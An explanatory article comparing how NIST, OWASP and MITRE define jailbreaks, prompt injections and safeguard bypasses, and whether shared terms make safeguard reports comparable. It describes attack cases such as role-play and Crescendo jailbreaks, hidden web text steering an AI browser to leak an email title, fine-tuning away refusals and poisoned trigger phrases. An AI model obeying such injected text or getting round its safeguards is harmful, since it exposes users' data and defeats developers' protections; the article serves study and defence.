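# How NIST, OWASP and MITRE define jailbreaks and safeguard bypasses, and whether shared terms make safeguard reports comparable

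## What are jailbreaks and prompt injections, and who defines them?

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are attacks that work by giving an AI system carefully chosen text. They usually target large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers use safeguards to try to stop people from using AI systems for harm. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering out dangerous answers, and closing abusive customers' accounts. Any defeat of a safeguard is a safeguard bypass. Attackers can bypass safeguards in several ways, including by changing the model's weights (the numbers that hold what it learned in training) or by using prompts, the text that people type into the system. In everyday use, a jailbreak is a safeguard bypass achieved through prompts.

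In a prompt injection, the model treats text from an untrusted source as instructions, which override those from a more trusted party. This differs from a jailbreak, although the two often occur together and many writers have used the names interchangeably. Security professionals can look up such terms in three reference works, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) and the non-profit organisation MITRE, but the three draw the boundaries in different places. The differences matter because AI companies and government testers use these terms when they publish claims about how well safeguards hold up.

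### Two cases

In the simplest jailbreak, a single user gets a chatbot to provide something it has refused, such as help writing malware. The user might ask again as part of a story about a fictional character, or in small steps that each look harmless. Kumari's *Explained* describes both approaches. Microsoft described a well-known version of the second, called Crescendo, in 2024. It uses a series of innocuous questions to steer the model towards restricted material, in fewer than ten exchanges by Microsoft's account.

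In the other case, someone asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page, and a third party has planted text in that page telling any AI system that processes it to do something different. The planted text can be invisible to a human visitor. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) lists hiding it in the non-visible portions of a document among the known methods. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) discussed a demonstration, published by the browser company Brave, in which text on a web page led an AI browser to go to the user's Gmail account, fetch the title of a recent email and pass it to an outside website. Brave told the browser's makers about the fault, but Willison could not tell from Brave's post whether they had fixed it.

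This is an indirect prompt injection, which a third party places in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The user is the victim here, not the attacker as in the malware case. Safeguards against harmful content, such as a filter for weapon recipes, may never be triggered, because opening an inbox and visiting a website are ordinary things for an assistant to do.

### Why text can defeat a safeguard

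A company that builds a product on a language model usually begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions that it places ahead of the user's input. The prompt might tell the model to act as a financial assistant and keep its answers short. System prompts are easy to write, and a developer can change one in a minute. Refusal training takes more work. After a model has learned from a very large body of text, its developer trains it further on judgements of its answers, rewarding it for refusing dangerous requests, until refusing becomes part of how it behaves under any system prompt. Filters are separate programs, often language models themselves, that inspect the model's inputs or outputs.

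Refusal training leaves gaps because the same model has also learned to follow instructions. Vassilev and colleagues describe two kinds. In one, the attacker makes the model's tendency to do as the user asks conflict with its tendency to refuse, as the role-play does. In the other, the attacker phrases a request in a form that the model understands but the refusal training did not cover, such as a less common language.

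Prompt injection has a different cause. A language model receives everything as a single sequence of text, including the system prompt, the user's question, web pages it has fetched and its own earlier replies. Unlike conventional software, it doesn't keep instructions separate from data, and Vassilev and colleagues trace indirect prompt injection to this combining of the two channels. Developers label the system, user and model parts of the sequence and train models to give some parts more weight than others, but this learned behavior can fail.

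Willison (2026) summarised on his blog experiments, published that June, in which Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models judge whose text they are processing partly by its style. Models could give user text that resembled their own internal reasoning the same authority as that reasoning, however the text was labelled. When the researchers reworded the attacks to remove that style but keep the meaning, the average success rate in their dataset fell from 61% to 10%. These results explain why labels alone have not solved the problem. Willison took them as confirmation that models cannot tell privileged text from untrusted text, but they cover only the models and attacks the researchers tested.

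### Where the two words came from

The term "prompt injection" dates from 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples on Twitter in which he told GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to output something else instead, and GPT-3 followed it, even when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. Willison (2022) argued in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that this was a security flaw and proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection.

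SQL is a language for querying databases. If a program builds a query by joining its own code to whatever a visitor types into a form, the visitor can type code and make the database run it. Developers were building products on GPT-3 in the same way, adding the user's words to the end of a prewritten prompt. The standard fix for SQL injection is to send the query and the visitor's text separately, and Willison hoped for something similar for prompts. Four days after his first post, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he had no reliable fix. In April 2023 he added to the first post that separating the prompt from the user's text looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with the current design of language models. The security firm Preamble also reported the weakness privately to OpenAI in 2022.

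AI users borrowed the word "jailbreak" from earlier computing. On Unix-like operating systems, a "jail" confines a program to one part of the file system, and the modern sense of "jailbreak" may have started with tools for escaping one. iPhone owners then used the word for removing limits that Apple had built into the phone. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collects the methods its first users had found by that evening for getting answers the system was supposed to refuse.

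Communities formed around jailbreaking at once. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and classed 1,405 of them as jailbreak prompts. One Reddit forum devoted to the subject gained 12,800 members in six months, and 28 accounts kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. The paper mostly relied on the communities' own labels, counting a prompt as a jailbreak if its author had tagged it as a jailbreak or a bypass, or had posted it in a place that existed for jailbreaks. As a check, three people independently sorted a sample of 400 prompts into jailbreak and ordinary ones, and they agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement). So people can recognise a typical jailbreak prompt, but prompts that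 nobody would post to a jailbreak forum are harder to classify.

Shen and colleagues also list prompt injection as one of several strategies that jailbreak prompts use, which makes Willison's term a subcategory of jailbreaking. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. As quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, he says that jailbreaking attacks the safety measures built into a model, while prompt injection attacks an application that combines a developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text. By that definition, talking a chatbot out of a refusal is not prompt injection if no developer's text is involved. Some specialists came to accept the distinction, and in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, one of them describes the online discussion that changed his mind.

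### The three bodies and their documents

NIST is a US Department of Commerce agency that works on measurement, technical standards and testing. Its definitions appear in a report by Vassilev and colleagues, a team of six from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the US and British governments' AI institutes. The first edition came out in January 2024 and the current one in March 2025, when NIST said it planned yearly updates. The report is meant for people who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. Vassilev and colleagues note that different professional communities use different terms, and they offer their taxonomy as a "common language" on which later standards and practice guides can build. It covers far more than chatbots, including attacks on image classifiers and the poisoning of training data, but leaves out conventional hacking of the computers that AI systems run on.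 The 2025 edition has an index that numbers each class of attack, which NIST hoped would make communication between practitioners more consistent.

The report's guidance is voluntary. According to a footnote, it creates no legal standard, requirement or defence under any law.

OWASP is an open community of security practitioners, known since the early 2000s for its ranked list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. Its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* does the same for software built on large language models. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition on 3 August 2026 and credits it to hundreds of experts, with research based on thousands of real incidents. It is written for developers, software architects, security teams and the executives in charge of them. Unlike a taxonomy, a ranked list is meant to help teams decide what to worry about first. Its categories are chosen for their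 importance, so it does no great harm if two of them overlap or if a rare kind of attack fits none of them. OWASP also provides a crosswalk, a table that links the categories of one framework to those of another, between its ten risks and NIST's work, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI and other lists.

MITRE is a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government. Security teams know it best for ATT&CK, a catalogue of what intruders do when they attack a computer network. MITRE ATLAS is the counterpart for attacks on AI systems. In ATLAS, a tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, such as getting a first foothold, and a technique is a way of achieving that aim. An analyst can label each step of an incident with an ATLAS technique, so the catalogue is more useful for recording what an attacker did than for deciding whether a safeguard worked well.

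The NIST, OWASP and MITRE schemes are not formal standards like those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which go through committees of national delegates and a vote by member countries before publication. NIST came closest to this process by taking public comments on a draft. A company can follow one scheme, mix them or ignore them all.

### Safeguard reports

A safeguard report is a published account, by a developer or an outside evaluator, of how well an AI system's safeguards withstood attacks. Many developers include one in the system card, the document they release with a new model. The most common figure in these reports is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a test counts as successful. Shen and colleagues, for example, found five jailbreak prompts in 2023 that reached a rate of 0.95 on the versions of ChatGPT then in use. That rate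 depends on what the tester counts as an attempt and as a success.

Safeguard evaluators measure different things. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that the system prevented 71% of prompt injections without added safeguards and 89% with them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. It jailbroke Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each, but the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood its attacks. A buyer or regulator can compare the four models because one team tested them all in the same way. Comparing those results with Anthropic's 89% would be meaningless, but readers can see why only if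 they know that FAR.AI tested jailbreaks and Anthropic tested prompt injections.

A disagreement over the word "jailbreak" had large consequences in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. Anthropic could not comply in any narrower way, so it disabled both models for every customer. By Anthropic's account, the government believed that somebody had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic called it a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning one that works for a particular kind of request and does not unlock the model generally. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown the government's report, saw no bypass at all. Fable 5 had refused to review some code for security flaws but then agreed to repair the same code, and in her view, which Willison quotes with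 approval, defenders need such a model for exactly that kind of repair. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed with Anthropic that the finding was minor, but conceded that little about it was public. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the milder wording, and its statement is also the main source for what the government thought.

With a shared definition, each side would have had to name the safeguard that had failed and what it was meant to prevent, the points on which they really disagreed. This would not have settled whether Fable 5 was dangerous. Fable 5 returned after about three weeks.

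The industry responded in November 2026, when the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, proposed a common method for rating the severity of jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the scale security teams use to score ordinary software flaws. The method grades a jailbreak by how much capability an attacker gains, how wide its scope is and how easily others could use it. Raters can only apply it to something they already agree is a jailbreak, and the government and Moussouris did not agree on that.

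## How does NIST define and classify a jailbreak?

NIST's definition of a jailbreak is narrower than the everyday one. In the 2025 edition of their report, Vassilev and colleagues define it as an attack in which the system's own user tries to get around restrictions on the model's outputs by using prompts. NIST puts the same wording in a different category if a third party plants it in a web page, and does the same with a prompt meant to steal data. Classifying an attack under NIST's scheme therefore requires knowing what the attacker wants and what the attacker can control.

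### Goals and capabilities

The 2025 edition covers predictive AI, such as image classifiers, separately from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Chatbots belong to the generative half, where Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four goals, each with a number:

- In an availability breakdown (NISTAML.01), the attacker disrupts other people's access to the system, for example by making it waste time on a pointless task.
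- In an integrity violation (NISTAML.02), the attacker makes the system fail at its own job and produce something that serves the attacker, such as a false summary of a document.
- In a privacy compromise (NISTAML.03), the attacker gains access to restricted information, such as training data, the model's weights or files that the model can read.
- In misuse enablement (NISTAML.04), the attacker gets round technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use.

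NIST applies the usual security headings of availability, integrity and privacy to both predictive and generative AI, and adds misuse enablement for generative AI only. A jailbreak resembles an integrity violation in that the model departs from what its owner intended. But the victim of an integrity violation is typically a user who trusted the answer, while in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and gets the answer they wanted.

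Vassilev and colleagues explain "technical restrictions" as defences applied to the system, such as system prompts and refusal training. They do not say which uses an owner should restrict. They reason that the methods for getting round restrictions are often the same across models and kinds of misuse, so a taxonomy can classify the methods without specifying what each developer is trying to prevent.

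Under this definition, a prompt that counts as an attack on one company's chatbot may be an ordinary request to a model whose owner has set no such limit. Someone who gets a scam email from a model that never refused has misused it but circumvented nothing, so misuse enablement does not apply. The restriction also need not concern harm. If a shop's system prompt limits its assistant to questions about orders, then on a literal reading, a customer who talks the assistant into writing poetry has carried out the same class of attack as someone who obtains a weapon recipe.

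NIST also sorts attacks by what the attacker can control. An attacker with query access can send inputs to a model and receive its answers, as any chatbot customer can. Resource control is the ability to change something the model will read while it works, such as a web page or a document. An attacker with training data control can insert or alter some of the examples from which a model learns. Model control means the ability to change the weights, either through a fine-tuning service that a developer offers to customers or on a downloaded copy of a model with public weights. (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular purpose.)

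Two smaller dimensions are whether the attack happens during the model's training or after its release, and how much the attacker knows about the system, from full knowledge ("white-box") to little or none ("black-box").

### How the definitions nest

The glossary of the 2025 edition holds seven terms that bear on safeguard bypasses. The table gives their content in shortened form.

| Term | Meaning in NIST's glossary | Relation to the other terms |
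|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting attack | An attack by the system's primary user through query access | Includes jailbreaks and direct prompt injection |
| Jailbreak | A direct prompting attack intended to get round restrictions on model outputs, such as refusals | A kind of direct prompting attack |
| Prompt injection | An attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party | Includes the direct and indirect kinds |
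| Direct prompt injection | A direct prompting attack that exploits prompt injection | The overlap of direct prompting and prompt injection |
| Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection through resource control, not through the user's input | A kind of prompt injection |
| Misuse enablement | Getting round technical restrictions that the owner has placed on the system's use | The usual goal of a jailbreak |
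| Fine-tuning circumvention | Fine-tuning that removes refusals or other safeguards inside the model | Serves misuse enablement through model control |

NIST's terms overlap rather than form a single hierarchy, because NIST defines direct prompting attacks by who carries them out and prompt injection by the weakness the attacker exploits. A customer who tricks the shop assistant into revealing its system prompt has carried out a direct prompt injection but not a jailbreak. A customer who overrides the system prompt to get forbidden content has done both. Talking a model with no system prompt out of a refusal is a jailbreak but not a prompt injection. Willison asked for a similar distinction, but he treats jailbreaking and prompt injection as separate attacks, while NIST allows one attack to be both.

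Vassilev and colleagues apply the same distinction to public benchmarks. They list JailbreakBench, HarmBench and several others as tests of susceptibility to jailbreaks, and describe AgentDojo as a test of whether data returned by outside tools can hijack an AI agent, a system that acts on its own to pursue a goal.

The word "intended" in NIST's definition of a jailbreak could change what a tester counts. If she sends a model 100 prompts meant to get past its refusals and three work, the glossary counts 100 jailbreaks, though most people would say she had found three. The glossary's entry for misuse enablement describes an actual circumvention, so the 97 failed prompts would not count under that term. In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, the finding was a jailbreak on NIST's wording only if Anthropic's restriction covered repairing the code as well as reviewing it, and if the person asking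 for the repair meant to get around that restriction.

NIST is also unclear about whether bypassing a separate filter counts as a jailbreak. The glossary's phrase "restrictions placed on model outputs" would naturally include filters. But in the main text on misuse, Vassilev and colleagues write of attackers who bypass "model-level defenses", and say that manual techniques always aim to compromise a safety defence at the level of the model. A separate filter is not part of the model. The wider reading seems right, because their definition of misuse enablement covers defences applied to the whole system, and they warn that filters are vulnerable to attack too. Still, a developer who wanted to leave filter failures out of its jailbreak count could quote NIST in support.

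### From an attack to its number

Suppose a user asks a public chatbot for malware as part of a story. In NIST's terms, this is an attack on a generative AI system after release. The user wants something the owner has restricted, so the goal is misuse enablement (NISTAML.04). The user can only type and read the replies, so this is a black-box attack through query access. NIST calls an attack by the primary user through query access a direct prompting attack, and a direct prompting attack intended to get past a refusal is a jailbreak. NIST calls the technique in this example role-play and lists it among the manual methods.

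NIST's index groups attacks by the attacker's goal and has one entry under "Misuse Violations", NISTAML.018. Neither jailbreaking nor role-play has its own number.

NISTAML.018 also covers users who extract private information from a model or manipulate an agent into running database commands. If an incident record gives only this number, readers can't tell whether a jailbreak took place. If it also gives NISTAML.04, the two numbers together roughly mean "jailbreak".

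The case of the AI browser that passed on the title of a user's email can be classified more exactly. The attacker controlled a web page, so the attack is an indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), and its goal is privacy compromise (NISTAML.03). Another entry, NISTAML.039, covers compromising connected resources. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate it with an attacker who prompts a model built into an email program to forward messages to the attacker's inbox. For generative AI, the index has nine entries under privacy but only one under misuse, the category that most safeguards against harmful content are meant to address.

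### Three families of technique

Vassilev and colleagues sort direct prompting attack techniques into three broad families, focusing on attacks that enable misuse. In optimization-based attacks, the attacker defines a numerical score for how closely the model's response matches the behavior they want, then uses a program to search for inputs that raise the score. Some searches need access to the model's weights because they use its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the score. Others just test many candidate inputs.

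Attackers without access to a closed model's weights can sometimes find an attack on a model with public weights and use it on the closed one. NIST calls an attack "transferable" if it works on models other than the one it was found on, and "universal" if it works across a range of separate queries. Anthropic used "non-universal" in much the same sense when it played down the Fable 5 finding.

In manual methods, people write the prompts. NIST divides these methods by which of the two gaps in refusal training they exploit, so role-play and translation into a less common language fall into different groups.

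In automated model-based red teaming, one model writes attacks, a target model responds and another model judges whether the response is harmful. The attacker needs only query access to the models, and no person has to refine the attempts.

Crescendo appears in this last family, although it began as a manual attack and researchers later automated it by having another language model write the prompts. So the families classify attacks by how the prompts were produced, and the same conversation could belong to either the manual or the automated family. NIST gives none of the families its own number, so two testers could both report "jailbreaks, NISTAML.018" when one had typed forty prompts by hand and the other had used a program to try thousands.

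### Where the 2025 edition contradicts itself

NIST planned several uses for the index, which was new in 2025. In slides for the talk *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) wrote that it would allow precise references to attacks and mitigations, help companies build products that check compliance, and support university teaching. These uses require each number to have one meaning, but some labels in the index differ from the headings with the same numbers in the main text.

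| Number | Label in the index | Heading in the main text |
|---|---|---|
| NISTAML.018 | Prompt Injection | Direct Prompting Attacks |
| NISTAML.027 | Misaligned Outputs | Integrity Attacks, within indirect prompt injection |
| NISTAML.037 | Training Data Attacks, under privacy | Training-time attacks, with poisoning as the examples |
| NISTAML.038 | Data Extraction | Information Extraction |
| NISTAML.016 | No entry | Availability Attacks, within indirect prompt injection |
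| NISTAML.017 | No entry | Time-consuming background tasks |

Some of these mismatches are harmless, such as the one between data extraction and information extraction. The mismatch over NISTAML.018, the number a jailbreak receives, is more serious because its two labels have different meanings. Talking a bare model out of a refusal is a direct prompting attack, but it is not a prompt injection as the glossary defines the term. That jailbreak therefore belongs under NISTAML.018 according to the heading but not according to the index.

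This looks like an unfinished renaming. In the previous edition, Vassilev and colleagues titled the corresponding section "Direct Prompt Injection Attacks". For 2025 they introduced the wider term "direct prompting attack" and made direct prompt injection a subset of it. The 2025 subsection on defences still uses "direct prompt injection", even where it recommends training against jailbreaks. Vassilev's slides also list "prompt injection" next to "indirect prompt injection", as though the unqualified term meant the direct kind. The main-text heading is therefore the better guide to what NISTAML.018 covers, but software that reads only the index will miss it.

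The index's omissions under misuse are harder to explain. It lists only NISTAML.018 there, but the 2025 edition's diagram of attacks on generative AI shows several kinds. The diagram places each kind of attack beside the goal it serves and the capability it requires. Around misuse, it shows direct prompting attacks, including jailbreaking, as well as indirect prompt injection, fine-tuning circumvention and training data poisoning.

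This affects fine-tuning circumvention most, because it has no number in the index. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can try to train the refusals out of it, and a tester who demonstrates this can quote NIST's definition but cannot cite a number. The nearest candidate is model poisoning, NISTAML.051, but Vassilev and colleagues use that heading for attackers who offer rigged models to other people. An attacker who uses fine-tuning to circumvent safeguards may only want an unrestricted model for personal use. Vassilev and colleagues also name the two attacks separately when they explain model control.

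Indirect prompt injection is a milder case. In the main text, Vassilev and colleagues link it to "at least three" goals, namely availability, integrity and privacy. "At least" does not rule out misuse as another goal, so the text is compatible with the diagram, and only the index lacks the entry.

NIST's use of "jailbreak" also varies. The glossary defines a jailbreak as a direct attack, carried out by the primary user. But in the passage on integrity attacks through indirect prompt injection, Vassilev and colleagues describe an attacker who uses a jailbreak to replace the system prompt with their own instructions. This attacker is a third party whose goal is not misuse. In that passage, "jailbreak" most likely means a style of wording that anybody can use, while the glossary defines it by the attacker and their purpose.

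The difference matters for products that read outside material. Suppose hidden text in an email causes an assistant to write malware that it would have refused to write for its own user. In everyday language this is a jailbreak, because the email's author got past the refusal with words alone, but it does not meet NIST's glossary definition because the user did nothing. The tester can record it as an indirect prompt injection, but the index does not list that attack under misuse.

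In their passage on supply chains, Vassilev and colleagues write that an attacker who poisons a model's training data could plant a word or phrase that later acts as a universal jailbreak. The attack has two stages, and only the first requires control of training data, which a jailbreak should not need. Planting the phrase is backdoor poisoning, NISTAML.023. Typing the phrase later to get past the model's refusals is a direct prompting attack, and it fits the glossary definition of a jailbreak. A tester who discovers such a phrase has found a jailbreak whose cause lies in the training data, and a record would need the numbers for both attacks to make that clear.

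### Changes between editions

NIST's terms for misuse changed between editions, which can also confuse readers of older documents. The January 2024 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, had a heading "Abuse Violations" in the section on indirect prompt injection, alongside availability, integrity and privacy. The 2025 edition has no such heading and no glossary entry for "abuse". Instead, it lists misuse enablement as one of attackers' four main goals and discusses it mainly in terms of attacks by the user.

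The 2024 edition's "abuse violations" and the 2025 edition's "misuse violations" are different categories. The 2024 heading belonged to a section about third parties who plant text, while a jailbreak in NIST's current sense requires the attacker to be the user. "Abuse violations" in a document from 2024 therefore does not necessarily refer to jailbreaks. Cisco, which employs two of the co-authors, treats the categories as the same on its blog, where it writes that the earlier edition added "misuse violations" for generative AI. The 2025 edition's keywords add to the confusion because they include "abuse" but not "misuse".

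NIST has acknowledged one mistake in the 2025 edition. On 1 April 2025 it uploaded a corrected file with updated author affiliations and better descriptions of the figures for readers who cannot see them. On 3 June it added a notice of an error on page x, to be dealt with in a future update or revision, but did not describe the error. Page x contains the index for predictive AI and the start of the index for generative AI. The misuse entry is on page xi, so the notice does not concern the attacks missing from it. The notice could conceivably refer to the label of NISTAML.018, which first appears on page x under availability, but the same label appears three more times on page xi.

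Vassilev and colleagues published an initial public draft of a new edition on 9 November 2026, and NIST is taking comments until 18 December. The draft has a new document number, SP 2400-102, and its abstract refers to "SI systems" where earlier editions had "AI systems". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. Searches of NIST's publications for the older term may therefore miss the draft.

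The more substantial change concerns agents, which received only a short section in 2025. NIST (2026) announced that the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and has a separate index for them. The 2025 definitions fit agents least well, because an agent spends much of its time reading material that its user did not write. The announcement mentions no change to the definitions of jailbreak or misuse enablement, but such a short notice probably wouldn't list glossary edits. Until NIST finalises the draft, the March 2025 text remains its latest completed edition, and authors who cite a NISTAML number should say which edition it comes from.

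## How does the OWASP Top 10 define a jailbreak?

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications has no separate entry for jailbreaks. It treats them as one form of prompt injection, which it labels LLM01 and has ranked first in every edition. OWASP also uses "prompt injection" more broadly than NIST does. Under its definition, any input that changes a model's behavior in an unintended way can be a prompt injection, so persuading a standalone model to drop a refusal counts as one.

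### What an entry contains

OWASP ranks risks to applications, so each entry describes a weakness, the damage it can cause and the measures developers can take. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines the weakness and lists six typical consequences, seven remedies and nine example scenarios. The consequences range from leaked data to arbitrary commands on connected systems. OWASP says their severity depends largely on the business context and on how much the model can do by itself. An injection that does little harm in a chatbot that only answers questions may be serious in an assistant that can send email.

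Several of OWASP's remedies, such as giving the application only the access it needs and requiring a person's approval for risky actions, limit the damage from an injection but don't prevent it. OWASP also recommends filters, clear marking of external content and instructions in the system prompt, but it doubts that any method of prevention is foolproof. A team could follow all seven pieces of advice and still have a model that is easy to manipulate, so a claim that an application "addresses LLM01" is weak evidence of how often attacks get through.

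One incident can also fall under several entries. When the AI browser leaked the title of an email, the planted text was an indirect prompt injection (LLM01) and the leak was Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02). If the browser had more access to the inbox than its task required, the incident also involved Excessive Agency, OWASP's name for giving a model too many functions or permissions, or too much freedom to act.

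### Jailbreaking in the 2025 edition

In the 2025 edition, a prompt injection vulnerability occurs when user prompts alter a model's behavior or output in unintended ways. The text can be invisible to people, as long as the model processes it. An injection is direct when the user's own input has this effect and indirect when the input comes from an outside source such as a website or a file.

Neither kind of prompt injection requires an attacker. OWASP gives the example of a company that puts an instruction in a job description to identify applications written by AI. An applicant who doesn't know about the instruction asks a language model to improve a CV and triggers the detection. OWASP calls this an unintentional injection, although nobody attacked the applicant's model and no safeguard failed. A count of LLM01 incidents can therefore include events that have nothing to do with safeguards.

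OWASP's 2025 Top 10 defines jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the attacker's inputs cause the model to "disregard its safety protocols entirely". The definition depends on the effect of the attack, so a failed attempt is not a jailbreak. It also doesn't require the attacker to be the user, so someone can jailbreak an assistant by hiding text in an email that gets it to write malware. Under NIST's glossary, this would not be a jailbreak.

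The word "entirely" in OWASP's definition is hard to apply. Suppose a user gets a chatbot to write malware as part of a story, but the chatbot still refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. The model has ignored one safety rule and followed the rest, so on a strict reading the attack is not a jailbreak. OWASP may instead mean that the model ignores its safety rules for one reply, but it doesn't say so. The strict reading would have suited Anthropic in the dispute over Claude Fable 5, when the company called the reported jailbreak non-universal.

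A partial bypass falls under LLM01 whether or not it counts as a jailbreak, because OWASP says that prompt injection in general can include bypassing safety measures. In one of OWASP's nine scenarios, an attacker adds a seemingly meaningless string of characters to a prompt to bypass the model's safety measures. This is a jailbreak in the everyday sense, but OWASP doesn't use the word there. The strict reading, which excludes partial bypasses, would matter only to someone who wanted to count jailbreaks separately.

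OWASP also says that application developers can reduce prompt injection through system prompts and input handling, but that effective prevention of jailbreaking requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. A company that builds a product on another company's model usually can't make those updates. It can filter inputs and outputs, switch to another model or wait for the model's developer to act. OWASP's intended readers can therefore do less about jailbreaks than about most other problems in the entry.

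### The older meaning

An older version of OWASP's *LLM01* entry, apparently from the 2023 list, uses "jailbreaking" differently, as another name for direct prompt injection, which occurs when a malicious user overwrites or reveals the system prompt.

Under the older wording, a customer who persuaded a shop's assistant to reveal its system prompt had jailbroken it. Under the 2025 wording, this is a direct prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because instructions about orders and refunds are not safety protocols. The older definition also did not cover talking a model with no system prompt out of a refusal, since there was no prompt to overwrite or reveal, but this is now a clear example of a jailbreak.

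The older definition also required an attacker who manipulates the model through crafted inputs, so accidents like the job applicant's did not count. The label stayed LLM01 across editions, so a reader who finds "jailbreak (LLM01)" in a security assessment can't tell what happened without knowing which edition the assessor used.

### The 2026 edition

In the 2026 edition, OWASP defines prompt injection as input from a legitimate user or a malicious actor that alters the model's behavior in ways the application developer did not intend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells software for testing AI agents, paraphrases the definition almost identically. In 2025 OWASP referred only to "unintended" changes and did not say whose intentions it meant.

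If both paraphrases are accurate, the application's developer now decides what counts as a prompt injection. Suppose a security firm builds a tool on somebody else's model and writes a system prompt that gets the model to produce attack code its maker had trained it to refuse. This would not be a prompt injection, because the tool works as the firm intended, but the model's maker might well call it a jailbreak.

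It is unconfirmed whether the 2026 entry kept, changed or dropped the 2025 sentence on jailbreaking. Infosecurity Magazine's account doesn't mention jailbreaking, but Respan's describes it as a kind of direct injection in which the attacker aims to make the model violate its safety protocols. This would be a real change from 2025, because it would exclude whoever wrote the malicious email, judge the attacker's goal instead of the effect, and remove the word "entirely". But Respan doesn't quote OWASP and may only have reworded the 2025 sentence. That sentence is safe to quote with its year, but anyone calling it current should first check the 2026 document, which OWASP offers for download.

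There is better evidence that OWASP widened the entry as a whole. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from another security vendor, names three areas of expansion, and Respan describes the same three:

- Cross-modal attacks hide instructions in an image or an audio file.
- Persistence in memory allows one injection to affect later conversations, because an assistant that keeps notes between sessions can save the planted instruction and read it again.
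- Agents can turn a manipulated output into an action on a real system.

Less of this is new than the vendors' summaries suggest. OWASP's 2025 entry already discussed cross-modal attacks, including a scenario with a malicious prompt inside an image, and described an injection's severity as depending on the model's freedom to act. It did not mention audio or memory, so these are clearer additions. Memory also complicates testing, because an injection planted in one conversation can appear to fail there and take effect in a later one.

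According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's leading advice for 2026 is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model may do and where its outputs may go. Steve Wilson, the founder of the list, made the same point in a September press release (OWASP, 2026), calling for enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do. Such controls work well for an assistant with access to an inbox, but they help less when the reply itself is harmful, since a person who wants malware only needs to read the answer. A filter on the model's outputs could still stop the reply if it recognised the malware.

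The new edition also replaced System Prompt Leakage with a wider entry called Hidden Context Exposure. According to Respan, the entry covers the unauthorised extraction, inference or reconstruction of anything the application gives the model but does not show the user. Besides the system prompt, this includes descriptions of the tools the model can use and policy text from a company's database. An exposure becomes a security problem when it reveals secrets, trust boundaries or rules that would materially help an attacker.

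OWASP has long advised developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Yet the first remedy in its 2025 advice on prompt injection is to write the model's role and limits into the system prompt. The two recommendations are compatible if developers use those instructions to make unwanted behavior less common and rely on controls outside the system prompt for security.

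### What a number refers to

Only Prompt Injection and Sensitive Information Disclosure kept their numbers in the 2026 list. The table lists the entries by number, following Respan's comparison of all three lists and OWASP's *2025 Top 10 Risk & Mitigations for LLMs and Gen AI Apps*. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports the same order for 2026.

| Label | 2023 (version 1.1) | 2025 | 2026 |
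|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection |
| LLM02 | Insecure Output Handling | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| LLM03 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| LLM04 | Model Denial of Service | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
| LLM05 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |
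| LLM06 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
| LLM07 | Insecure Plugin Design | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Excessive Agency | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |
| LLM09 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Model Theft | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling |

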